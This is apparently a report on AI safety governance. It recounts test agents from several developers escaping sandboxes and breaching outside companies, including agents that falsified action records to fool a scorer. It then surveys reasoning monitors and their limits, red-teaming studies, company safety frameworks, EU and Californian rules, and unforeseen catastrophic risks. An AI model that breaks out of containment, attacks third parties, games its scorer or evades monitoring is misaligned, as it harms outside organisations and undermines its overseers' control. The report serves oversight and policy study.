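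The earliest breach dated from April. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). For about three months, a search of a day or two would have revealed the problem, but Anthropic searched only after another company's failure had shown it what to look for.

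In Anthropic's tests, the models treated their targets as simulated, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the breach that Meta disclosed on 5 August to the same type of error, and contrasts both cases with OpenAI's, in which an agent found its own way out. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May (Willison, 2026).

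Several of these cases involved Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers. It ran the tests that led to the breaches at Meta and Google, and was also involved in incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Irregular linked Meta's breach to the same evaluation problem as the others. Irregular's involvement in these cases does not explain the attack on Hugging Face. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) notes that OpenAI said its incidents involving Irregular were separate from that attack.

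Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in July that two disclosures in nine days did not establish a pattern across the industry. The number of developers later rose to four with Meta and Google, but these are not four independent pieces of evidence, because a fault at one supplier can affect all its customers.

More generally, the developers seem to have assumed that a dangerous model could do no harm in a test, so they monitored tests less closely than the products they sold. OpenAI had been monitoring its models' written reasoning for some time, but mainly when its own staff used them for coding, and much less in research tests. Anthropic caught state-sponsored spies misusing Claude in 2025 because it was monitoring its customers, but it missed breaches by models in its own evaluation runs. Each company could have recognised the general danger, since the tests were designed to measure how well a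 model could break into computers.

### What failed and what limited the damage

Targeted mitigations and general protections both failed at OpenAI, though for different reasons.

| Protection | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, standing instructions and action reviews used in OpenAI's products | Targeted | Not in use during the test |
| Repairs of 5 and 6 July | Targeted | Agents found another flaw by 8 July |
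| Isolation of the test environment | General | Failed |
| OpenAI's monitoring | General | Gave early alerts, but staff let testing continue or resume |
| Hugging Face's monitoring and cancelling of credentials | General | Detected the intrusion and shut the agents out |
| Stopping the test and the model | General | Worked, six days after the attack had ended |

OpenAI has since tried some of the missing safeguards on the same kind of test. With the instructions and supporting software from OpenAI's products, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems. Its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the filters, because it cannot measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. But that reason does not apply to monitoring, since a second model can read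 an agent's reasoning and alert a person without making the agent less capable.

The repairs of early July show the weakness of a targeted mitigation. OpenAI's staff studied a real attack and fixed the flaws behind it, but agents found another flaw within days. A longer halt to the tests, or a test environment with no working route outwards, would have covered that flaw as well. OpenAI's sandboxes were separate from each other but relied on a shared service, so a weakness in that service affected all of them. Fukushima's layers of protection had a similar problem, because many of them depended on electricity.

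Hugging Face did better with general protection. It monitored for unusual activity of any kind, and its staff could cancel credentials and rebuild computers without knowing who was responsible. It had heard forecasts of attacks by AI agents, but had no reason to expect one from a developer's test. Safeguards on commercial AI models slowed the investigation. The models refused to analyse the attack because their filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers.

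OpenAI did not need an explanation to stop the agents either. On 19 July it began shutting down the test about five and a half hours after the first alert, although in that time agents had gained control of more of its internal systems. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all versions of the research model, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of that model and others derived from it. It published its technical explanation on 26 August.

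These measures came too late to help Hugging Face. If the staff on call had stopped ExploitGym on 27 June and kept it stopped until they understood the message board, the July attack would very probably not have happened. OpenAI paused its tests from 5 to 7 July, but restarted them once it had repaired the known flaws.

Besides suspending its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic temporarily halted some training, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Such a halt reduces later risk only if people use the time to search their records and strengthen controls.

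### Whether the changes reach beyond this attack

Some of OpenAI's changes address only the route its agents took. The company removed the shared service from its research environment, disabled its internal version of ExploitGym and is training models not to trust messages from unverified channels. These fixes are sensible, but agents in a different test may never encounter the same conditions.

Other changes cover a wider class of failures. OpenAI now designs its research systems on the assumption that any one part may be compromised, and places independent barriers around it. It is also extending its monitoring of written reasoning and aims to cover every use of a model that has access to tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June the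 staff on call needed a reason to stop it. They can apply the new rule to a failure that nobody has described, as long as something triggers an alert.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI's researchers improved the monitoring after studying this attack. The monitoring also depends on agents writing down what they intend. These agents did so openly, even while looking for ways to falsify the record of their actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified actions, all of them apparently small trials. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and paid little attention to people, so the attack provides little evidence of how well the monitoring would work on agents hiding from human investigators.

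Nobody outside OpenAI has published an assessment of whether these measures are adequate. Wijk and colleagues had agreed to leave safeguards and remedies out of their investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine these as well, including whether a developer's planned countermeasures would address the causes. In August, several of OpenAI's measures were still only planned, such as a tool for halting any test across the company and a way to stop tests automatically when staff do not respond.

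In a passage that Willison quoted on 1 October 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green imagined a similar situation outside a laboratory, with personal AI agents in place of OpenAI's test agents, and email, Slack and shared documents in place of their message board. He thought this combination could produce a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next. OpenAI's new barriers around its research systems would not contain such a worm, because the agents would be working for different people on computers that no single company controls.

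## Company safety frameworks and the EU Code of Practice: who must look for unlisted risks

Describing a risk, such as the worm Green imagined, does not oblige anyone to prepare for it. Whether an AI developer prepares depends largely on its safety framework, its published policy for identifying, assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. Twelve developers published frameworks after making commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Most name two to four kinds of danger to test for. Under European rules, developers are now also asked to look for dangers beyond a fixed list, something OpenAI had promised to do in 2023.

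### OpenAI's search for "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) named four categories of catastrophic risk to track: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It called this list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and made the search for new categories one of its five main elements.

OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for the search. It would follow new research and watch for misuse of the company's models. If the team found a new kind of danger, it would use a monthly report to the company's leaders and board to argue for adding that danger to the list. An advisory group would assess the case, the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could reverse the decision.

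Published research and observed misuse mostly reveal dangers that someone has already described or encountered. The search was therefore better suited to finding known but unlisted risks than unanticipated ones. OpenAI's sample scorecard included a row for "unknown unknowns" and rated the risk low. OpenAI stressed that the ratings were only illustrations, but it is hard to see how anyone could have filled in that row with real results.

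The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer mentions unknown unknowns, and none of the twelve entries in its change log mentions dropping the search for them. OpenAI may have continued the search without promising it in public. The new version commits the company to reviewing its categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information", but doesn't assign anyone to look for that information.

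According to the change log, OpenAI gave less priority to safety drills, which the beta had recommended at least once a year. OpenAI said it would test its safeguards continuously instead. Drills offer some general protection, because staff who have practised an emergency shutdown can use it in emergencies they did not rehearse.

The second version tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

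| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | People can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Net new | Nobody could cause this harm, at this scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 |
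| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it |

An unanticipated risk cannot meet the first criterion. Damage to the ozone layer would have failed it in 1973, because nobody had yet published an explanation of how a leaking refrigerator could affect the stratosphere. The criteria are a reasonable way to choose what to test, since nobody can write a test for a harm that nobody has described. But the beta also included a search for risks missing from its list.

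Three categories met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also listed five research categories for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria. One of these is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use. The second list partly makes up for the lack of a search for unlisted risks because it can include poorly understood risks before anyone can measure them, though someone still has to identify them first.

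Persuasion is no longer on either list. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems it raises needed solutions across society. The company said it would handle persuasion through its rules on political use and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presented the whole revision as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

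The second version also described a risk close to the escape of July 2026. Its cybersecurity entry warned that models able to act alone for long periods might bypass sandboxes and monitoring, and so compromise OpenAI's ability to control every other risk. It called for strong safeguards against misaligned models before any large-scale internal use of a model with high cyber capabilities. The agents still escaped, so a listed risk can cause harm even when safeguards have been assigned to it.

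Listing cybersecurity as a risk did let OpenAI define in advance when it must act, which nobody can do for an unidentified danger. Its 2025 framework requires a halt to further development at the highest cybersecurity threshold until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach that threshold.

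### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examine how other developers handled the same problem in early 2025. They wrote it for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, but the views are their own.

In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic promised "a compelling case" that no threat it had left untested represented a substantial amount of risk. Taken literally, that promise requires a solution to the completeness problem. Yet the policy left out highly persuasive AI because Anthropic did not think the capability was well enough understood. Collman and his co-authors call this an obvious counterexample to the promise. Their objection is partly unfair, because Anthropic made the promise separately for each capability threshold,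 and persuasion had no threshold. But the omission shows how a company can thoroughly examine each subject it chooses and still leave out another.

Google DeepMind set the thresholds in its February 2025 policy by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" from a model to severe harm. When SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that rates developers' risk management, assessed the twelve frameworks later that year, DeepMind was the only developer to cover all four areas SaferAI suggested: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Its list was therefore broader than OpenAI's, but a danger still needed a foreseeable path to severe harm to be included.

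### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0 per cent for something the framework never mentions to 100 per cent for the highest possible standard. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

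Every developer scored between 0 and 10 per cent on identifying unknown risks. Amazon and G42 hinted that red teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia said it might test for "emerging risks", but no developer described a process for finding them. OpenAI scored highest on risk identification as a whole, at 32 per cent, mainly because it divided known risks into finer categories and gave criteria for including them. Its 2023 framework would probably have scored better on unknown risks, since it had a named team and a procedure.

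These scores measure published commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Anthropic had described open-ended red teaming in 2022, for example, but the researchers gave credit only for practices in the framework. xAI had promised to share test results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. The researchers also gave companies credit for having a process even if the process was bad.

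SaferAI is not a neutral judge of the standard either, because it took the criteria from a risk management framework that its own staff had proposed. A low score therefore partly reflects disagreement with SaferAI about what a policy should contain. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. SaferAI and another group both gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent, but SaferAI gave Meta 21 per cent and the other group gave it 5.

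These problems affect the ranking more than the result on unknown risks, because anyone can check whether a framework assigns people to look for new categories of risk. But the result goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version that SaferAI had assessed, and the scores do not cover the new version.

### The case for a short list

Every category on a list needs experts, tests and a threshold. An invented example shows why a developer might prefer to cover a few categories well. Suppose it has 12 testers and 12 possible categories of danger. Four testers working together on a category catch nine out of ten dangerous capabilities, while one tester alone catches three out of ten. Every 1,000 models have 10 dangerous capabilities in each of the three main categories and one in each of the other nine, for a total of 39.

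| Plan | Caught if the other nine categories are minor | Caught if all twelve are equally dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Four testers on each main category | 27 of 39 | 27 of 120 |
| One tester on every category | about 12 of 39 | 36 of 120 |

Neither plan catches a risk outside the twelve categories. The short list is much better if the developer has judged the other nine categories correctly and worse otherwise, so the case for it depends on good reasons for leaving them out. Few developers give such reasons, and SaferAI scored only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 above 10 per cent for explaining their exclusions.

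Cohere, which makes language models for businesses, said it excluded radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously, because it considered studies of their likelihood limited in "methodological maturity and transparency". This fairly describes some of the research. But weak evidence about a danger does not show that the danger is small, and Cohere's rule would keep a new risk off the list during the years before anyone has studied it properly.

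*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the work behind SaferAI's criteria, puts the burden of proof on a developer who wants to exclude a known risk. The developer could do so only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. This would stop a company from ignoring a risk because it is hard to measure. It would also produce a very long list, since scientists seldom agree that an AI risk is negligible.

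Collman and his co-authors make the more basic complaint that a tidy list makes people think they understand the dangers better than they do. They compare a developer to someone crossing a minefield, who must avoid the mines he can detect, get better at detecting them, and avoid stepping on those he cannot yet detect. They find that most frameworks attempt the first task but that the third is largely absent. They also point out that wide coverage can be nearly worthless against an opponent who searches for gaps, even if it stops most failures that happen by chance. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved more like such an opponent.

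For OpenAI, this criticism addressed the 2023 beta, which promised a search for new categories. Collman and colleagues dismissed that promise as a passing mention, so they would presumably think less of the later version, which dropped it.

They propose that each developer estimate the total risk from its models, including risks it has not identified, and publish the number even if it is partly a guess. Outsiders could then challenge the estimate. But a number can create false confidence as easily as a list can, as the overly narrow error range in the Reactor Safety Study showed, and AI developers would have much less operating experience to work from than that study had. Developers could attempt the third task without an estimate, by putting barriers between a model and the things it could damage.

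They also describe a more modest practice from the oil industry that would be easier to adopt. Oil companies often count a risk as unknown if they have not formally documented it, even if someone at the company knew about it. After an accident or a near miss, investigators try to get such risks documented, with a plan or a manager's signature accepting the risk. This addresses known but unlisted risks, such as the message boards that some of OpenAI's staff had seen before July.

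### Open-ended red teaming

Campos and his co-authors want developers to search the literature first and then use open-ended red teaming to look for risks the literature doesn't cover. Most preparation, such as setting thresholds, can happen before a model exists, but this red teaming requires a model to explore.

The testers would come from inside and outside the company and would need relevant expertise, enough time and good access to the model. The developer would have to promise not to suppress what outsiders found. The team would sort its findings in stages, using tools such as fishbone diagrams early on and examining the more serious findings more closely. A severe new risk would go through a full analysis, and the developer would revise its scenarios and tests. Without that last step, a finding may change nothing, as happened with the expert testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update.

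Their example concerns the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Suppose a developer assumes that a model can help someone make a biological weapon only by using what it learned in training. The developer removes dangerous material from the training data, tests the model for that knowledge and finds little. Later models can take in far more text, so a user can supply the missing material in the conversation. The old test might still find little, even though the model has become more useful to an attacker. Red teamers who noticed this would have found a new route to a harm that was already on the list. This is easier than finding a new kind of harm, because they already know which outcome to look for.

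Which risks are found also depends on who looks for them. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) discusses the criticism that a developer's own red team tends to favour the company's categories of harm over those that users might describe, and that its members may be too alike to notice much else. The paper reports on public exercises meant to correct this, including one in autumn 2024 that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people.

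The people in that exercise were diverse, but their tasks specified which failures to produce. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel assistant make factual mistakes, and a film guide reveal spoilers. In a second exercise, testers chosen from the 30 highest scorers worked through six categories from an existing scheme. They were also asked to judge how useful the scheme was, which is one way to learn what it leaves out. A large group of testers can find many ways to produce the listed failures without having any reason to report others.

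The study *Agents of Chaos* comes closer to what Campos and his co-authors propose. India's chief economic adviser described it in Mint, an Indian business newspaper. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six AI agents misbehave in a laboratory. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and permission to act for their owners. The researchers chose this method to find failures that nobody could anticipate by theory alone, and they documented 11 significant ones. Agents disclosed private medical records, wiped email servers and sent defamatory messages, and in one case they ran in a wasteful loop for nine days.

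Finding eleven failures in two weeks is a good result for such a small team. The count isn't a failure rate, because the researchers were trying to cause failures and nobody counted the ordinary requests that agents handled properly. The column is inconsistent about how surprising the results were. It says in one place that nobody had predicted the failures, and in another that several were unanticipated. The second description is more believable, because disclosure of private data appears in almost every catalogue of AI risks and the MIT repository already had a category for interactions between agents. The researchers added evidence of how such failures happen when an agent has memory, tools and several people giving it instructions.

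The column concludes that anyone who wants to release agents widely should first have to show, through long adversarial testing, that the agents are safe enough. Longer tests would find more problems, but they would also need strong isolation, since the attack on Hugging Face began during a test.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks developers to do

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which is roughly the risk that the most capable models could do serious harm on a large scale. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties are law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

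The Code's chapter on safety and security sets out a procedure that begins with risks in general and only then turns to a fixed list:

1. The developer compiles a list of risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code offers examples to consider, such as damage to critical infrastructure or public mental health, and the concentration of power.
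2. To draw up this list, it consults three kinds of source. The first is general information, which can come from research, incident databases or expert interviews. The second is experience with its own and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. The third is information from the EU's AI Office, its panel of independent scientists and other bodies that the AI Office has endorsed.
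3. It examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic.
4. Whatever it finds, it also assesses four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
5. It writes scenarios for each systemic risk and tests the model. The testing has to include an open-ended part that looks for unexpected behaviour.
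6. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, adds safeguards if they are not, and reports its reasoning to the AI Office.
7. It continues to monitor the model after release and reports serious incidents.

In the third step, the Code lists sources of risk beyond a model's capabilities, including its tendencies, the tools and access people give it, and the setting in which they use it. Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks concentrate on capabilities and pay less systematic attention to access and setting. This gap matters for unanticipated failures, which can depend on what a model has access to. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* were dangerous partly because they had email accounts and permissions, and the same model in a plain chat window could not have wiped a server.

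The deadline for a first incident report depends on the type of harm. A developer has two days after learning that its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people's health, rights, property or the environment. These reports come too late to prevent the harm they describe. But other developers must take account of incidents involving similar models, so if the information reaches them, they can list a risk that the first company did not anticipate.

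The procedure is well suited to risks that are known but unlisted. An official can ask which sources a developer consulted and find that it ignored a well-known paper or an earlier near miss. It is much harder to prove that a developer should have imagined something nobody had described, and the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to effects that are actual or "reasonably foreseeable". The open-ended testing and the monitoring after release are the parts that help with unanticipated risks.

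The choice of the four specified risks was negotiated. Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament were worried about a draft that made it optional to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. The final Code included harmful manipulation among the four risks that every signatory must assess.

### Enforcement in Europe and California

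The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

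The Commission has had these powers for only two months, which is too little time for a contested case to show how strictly it will interpret the duty to look beyond the four risks. A company that signs the Code but barely documents its search has so far had little reason to fear the consequences.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and requires less. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which must include how they handle risks from models they use only internally. The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

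The more important difference is what a developer has to look for. The Californian law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A company can comply without asking what else might go wrong. The law does make the company publish its list, so others can see what is missing.

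### Persuasion's return and the problem of orphan risks

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet these requirements. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. Much of what OpenAI had called persuasion was back on a public list, 13 months after the company had removed it. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so the company now has two lists with different thresholds for severe harm. The older one starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while the newer one includes incidents with more than 50 deaths.

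Andrew Maynard, who studies how organisations deal with new technologies, uses this history in Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*. He compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He calls a risk an orphan when it matters to society but falls outside what a company has chosen to manage. He argues that a risk is more likely to remain in a company's framework if it is measurable, severe enough and auditable by outsiders, and if managing it puts the company at little disadvantage to its competitors.

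He sees little sign that manipulation suddenly became more likely between April 2025 and May 2026, but in that time regulators had begun to influence the list. The European rules are a more probable cause than California's, because California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation.

Maynard's paper is a preprint. As an experiment, he had Anthropic's model Fable 5 write a first version. He then rewrote it himself, but Anthropic is one of the companies he compares. The main facts about persuasion are in OpenAI's own documents, so they do not depend on his analysis.

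His argument is also a little harsh on OpenAI, which kept working on persuasion in 2025. But as Maynard points out, the company no longer had published thresholds for it or committed itself to particular responses, so outsiders could not tell whether its standards were slipping.

Manipulation's return to the list has so far restored only part of this. The new framework defines three tiers of severity for cyberattacks, with examples, but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is plausible, because an influence campaign depends on who runs it and how many accounts they control, which laboratory tests can't measure. Monitoring can also detect misuse that nobody wrote a test for, which is a reason to use general protection.

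OpenAI's public document names only the four risks that the Code specifies. The company may have found no others that qualified, or it may have reported more to the AI Office privately. Outsiders can't tell from the published version, which only summarizes what the company must submit.

Some risks could remain no one's responsibility even if every developer followed the Code carefully. Green's worm is an example, because it could spread between agents that run on different companies' models. Each developer assesses its own model and could conclude, perhaps correctly, that it would be harmless without the others. The Code calls for developers to consider how a model interacts with other systems, which gives them a reason to examine such a case, but it does not give any one of them the authority to test the agents together or switch them all off.

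## Protection against catastrophes that no one has foreseen

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to estimate the danger from human-made threats that, unlike Green's worm, nobody has described yet. He put the chance that one of them causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in 30. By existential catastrophe he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, a collapse from which people never recover, or a dystopia they cannot escape.

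### Ord's estimate for threats without a name

| Source of catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused threats | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused threats, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural disasters, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
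| Everything together | 1 in 6 |

On these figures, unidentified threats are about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war and make up roughly a fifth of the total risk. Ord said in an interview for the University of Oxford's *WE'RE ALL PLAYING RUSSIAN ROULETTE* that human-made risks have been far higher than natural ones since the invention of nuclear weapons.

For natural disasters, he could draw on the record of human survival, which spans about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 in 100 chance of wiping people out each century, the chance of lasting that long would be about 2 in a billion, so the true risk must be much lower. There is no such record for technologies that don't exist yet.

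People can still draw on a record of past surprises. A scientist who listed human-made threats to humanity in 1900 is unlikely to have thought of nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or advanced AI. If the next century brings three more such surprises, each with a 1 in 100 chance of ending in existential catastrophe, the total risk is about 3 per cent, which is close to Ord's figure. Three could be too low if people now invent powerful technologies faster than they used to. It could also be too high, because researchers now look for such threats, and a threat that somebody has described is counted in another row of the table.

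The 1 in 100 in that calculation is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. The total falls to about 1 in 330 if each surprise is as dangerous as Ord thinks nuclear war is, and rises to 27 per cent if each is as dangerous as he thinks AI is. Ord warns that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of 1 in 10 to 1 in 90 for unforeseen risks. Some readers have found even that range too confident. Nobody can check the estimate against events, because a century without a catastrophe is likely whether the risk is 3 per cent or 0.3 per cent. People also tend to remember a published number and let it shape their own guesses.

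These are good reasons not to rank unforeseen threats precisely against engineered pandemics, but weaker reasons to ignore unforeseen threats. Governments spend large sums to prevent nuclear war, and anyone who thinks unforeseen threats are even a fraction as dangerous should want to know what could be done about them.

### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked how societies should deal with such dangers and contrasted two strategies. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, while resilience means building the ability to cope with dangers after they appear and to learn from them. His choice between the two depended on how predictable the danger is and how much people know about what to do.

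| | People know what to do | People know little about what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger is predictable** | Anticipation | Mostly resilience |
| **The danger is unpredictable** | Mostly resilience | Resilience |

Measles belongs in the top left corner, since doctors know how to stop it and it predictably returns when vaccination rates fall. In 1930, damage to the ozone layer would have belonged in the bottom right.

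Wildavsky's case was partly about cost. A city that fears 50 disasters and has £100 million can spend £2 million preparing for each, or keep the whole sum for whichever one occurs. If it spends the money in advance, most of it will go on disasters that never happen, and nothing will be left for a 51st that the city did not think of.

His argument works best when mistakes are small enough to learn from. He wanted societies to proceed by trial and error, but they can't learn from an error that kills everyone. Money in reserve also has limits, because the city cannot buy a stock of food in the week the harvest fails. For the worst catastrophes, people would have to build most of their resilience beforehand.

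### Three chances to stop an extinction

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, describes three layers of defence. Human extinction requires a catastrophe to start, then to spread across the world, and finally to kill the survivors or prevent them from ever recovering. People can interrupt this sequence at each stage, by prevention, response or resilience. The probability of extinction from a given threat is

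p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the catastrophe starts, g the chance that it becomes global once it has started, and e the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. If these are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, then p is 0.01, or 1 per cent. Halving any one of them halves p, and halving all three cuts it to 1 in 800.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which factor they can halve the most times, and to pay less attention to absolute changes. In the example, lowering c by 0.05 halves the risk, but lowering e by 0.05 reduces it by only a tenth. A factor close to 1 is often hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for instance, the damage becomes global almost immediately, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and storing food. Cheap improvements in any one layer usually run out soon, so the paper recommends spreading a large budget over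 all three.

The three factors differ in how much people have to know before they can lower them. This table adds invented figures for what general measures might achieve against a threat that nobody has described:

| Factor | Before | Measures that do not require knowing the cause | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| c (it starts) | 0.1 | Safety rules for powerful new technologies, and ways for warnings to reach the people in charge | 0.09 |
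| g (it becomes global) | 0.2 | Watching for unusual damage, and practised plans for acting quickly | 0.15 |
| e (nobody recovers) | 0.5 | Refuges, stored food and preserved knowledge | 0.25 |
| Extinction | 1 in 100 | | about 1 in 300 |

Measures that don't depend on identifying a risk help least with prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a danger unseen if a small group could trigger it without knowing, and latent if very many people are causing it without knowing, as with asbestos. They suggest addressing both through general norms of risk management in institutions whose work could plausibly be dangerous, but someone still has to judge which institutions those are. Their other main suggestion, regular scanning for new risks, is a form of risk identification.

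Responding to a catastrophe depends less on knowing its cause than preventing it does. If cases of a disease double every three days, doctors who act 12 days earlier face a sixteenth as many, and they can notice unusual symptoms before anyone has found the virus. Response plans also have to remain usable during the event, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer.

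Resilience depends least on the cause, because survivors need food, water and shelter after almost any disaster.

Some measures strengthen all three layers at once. In 1977 two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife, in the deadliest accident in aviation history. A bomb at another airport had diverted extra planes there, and the crowding forced pilots to taxi on the runway. A small shock had removed the protection against a much larger one. A regional war could similarly remove the cooperation that countries would need in a pandemic, so preventing wars also reduces risks from other causes.

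### Refuges, food and seeds

The Swedish philosopher Karim Jebari argued in 2015 that probability calculations cannot deal with an extinction threat nobody has imagined, and that safety engineering, which uses barriers and reserves, offers a better model. For humanity as a whole, he proposed "isolated, self-sufficient, and continuously manned underground refuges" (quoted in Cotton-Barratt et al.).

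The refuge has to be occupied all the time because an unforeseen catastrophe may come without warning. People cannot escape a disease by entering a shelter after it has infected them. But the design still involves guesses about the threat. If a new crew enters every six months, a disease that goes undetected for eight months can enter with the crew.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead doubted that refuges would add much protection. Some people are already hard for a catastrophe to reach, including isolated peoples, submarine crews and the occupants of existing shelters. A purpose-built refuge matters only if the catastrophe kills all of them and spares the people inside.

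Suppose that of 100 possible global catastrophes, 60 would leave plenty of survivors even without a refuge and 30 would kill everyone, including people in refuges. A refuge can make a difference only in the other 10. If it saves humanity in half of those, extinction follows in 35 cases instead of 40, a reduction of one eighth, which is much less than the halving in the table above.

Jebari's side can reasonably answer that the existing groups are a poor substitute. A submarine carries food for only about three months, and nobody chose its crew or equipment for rebuilding a society. But Beckstead's point about the narrow range of cases still holds, and nobody knows how narrow that range is for threats nobody has described.

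Food reserves help in many more cases, including disasters that fall far short of extinction. Dust from an asteroid impact, ash from a volcano and smoke from burning cities would all block sunlight and ruin harvests, so the same store of grain would help in all three cases. The world's cereal stocks usually equal about four months of consumption. To get through five years without a harvest, countries would need about 15 times as much, or ways to produce food with little sunlight.

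A reserve of seeds has the best record of success. Since 2008 Norway has kept duplicates from the world's crop collections in a vault inside a mountain on Svalbard, in the Arctic. An agricultural research centre made the first withdrawal in 2015, because the civil war in Syria had cut it off from its seed bank near Aleppo. The people who stored the seeds did not need to predict that war. The vault's designers had counted on the surrounding ground staying frozen, but soon after the withdrawal, unusually warm weather sent meltwater into the entrance tunnel. The water froze before it reached the seeds.

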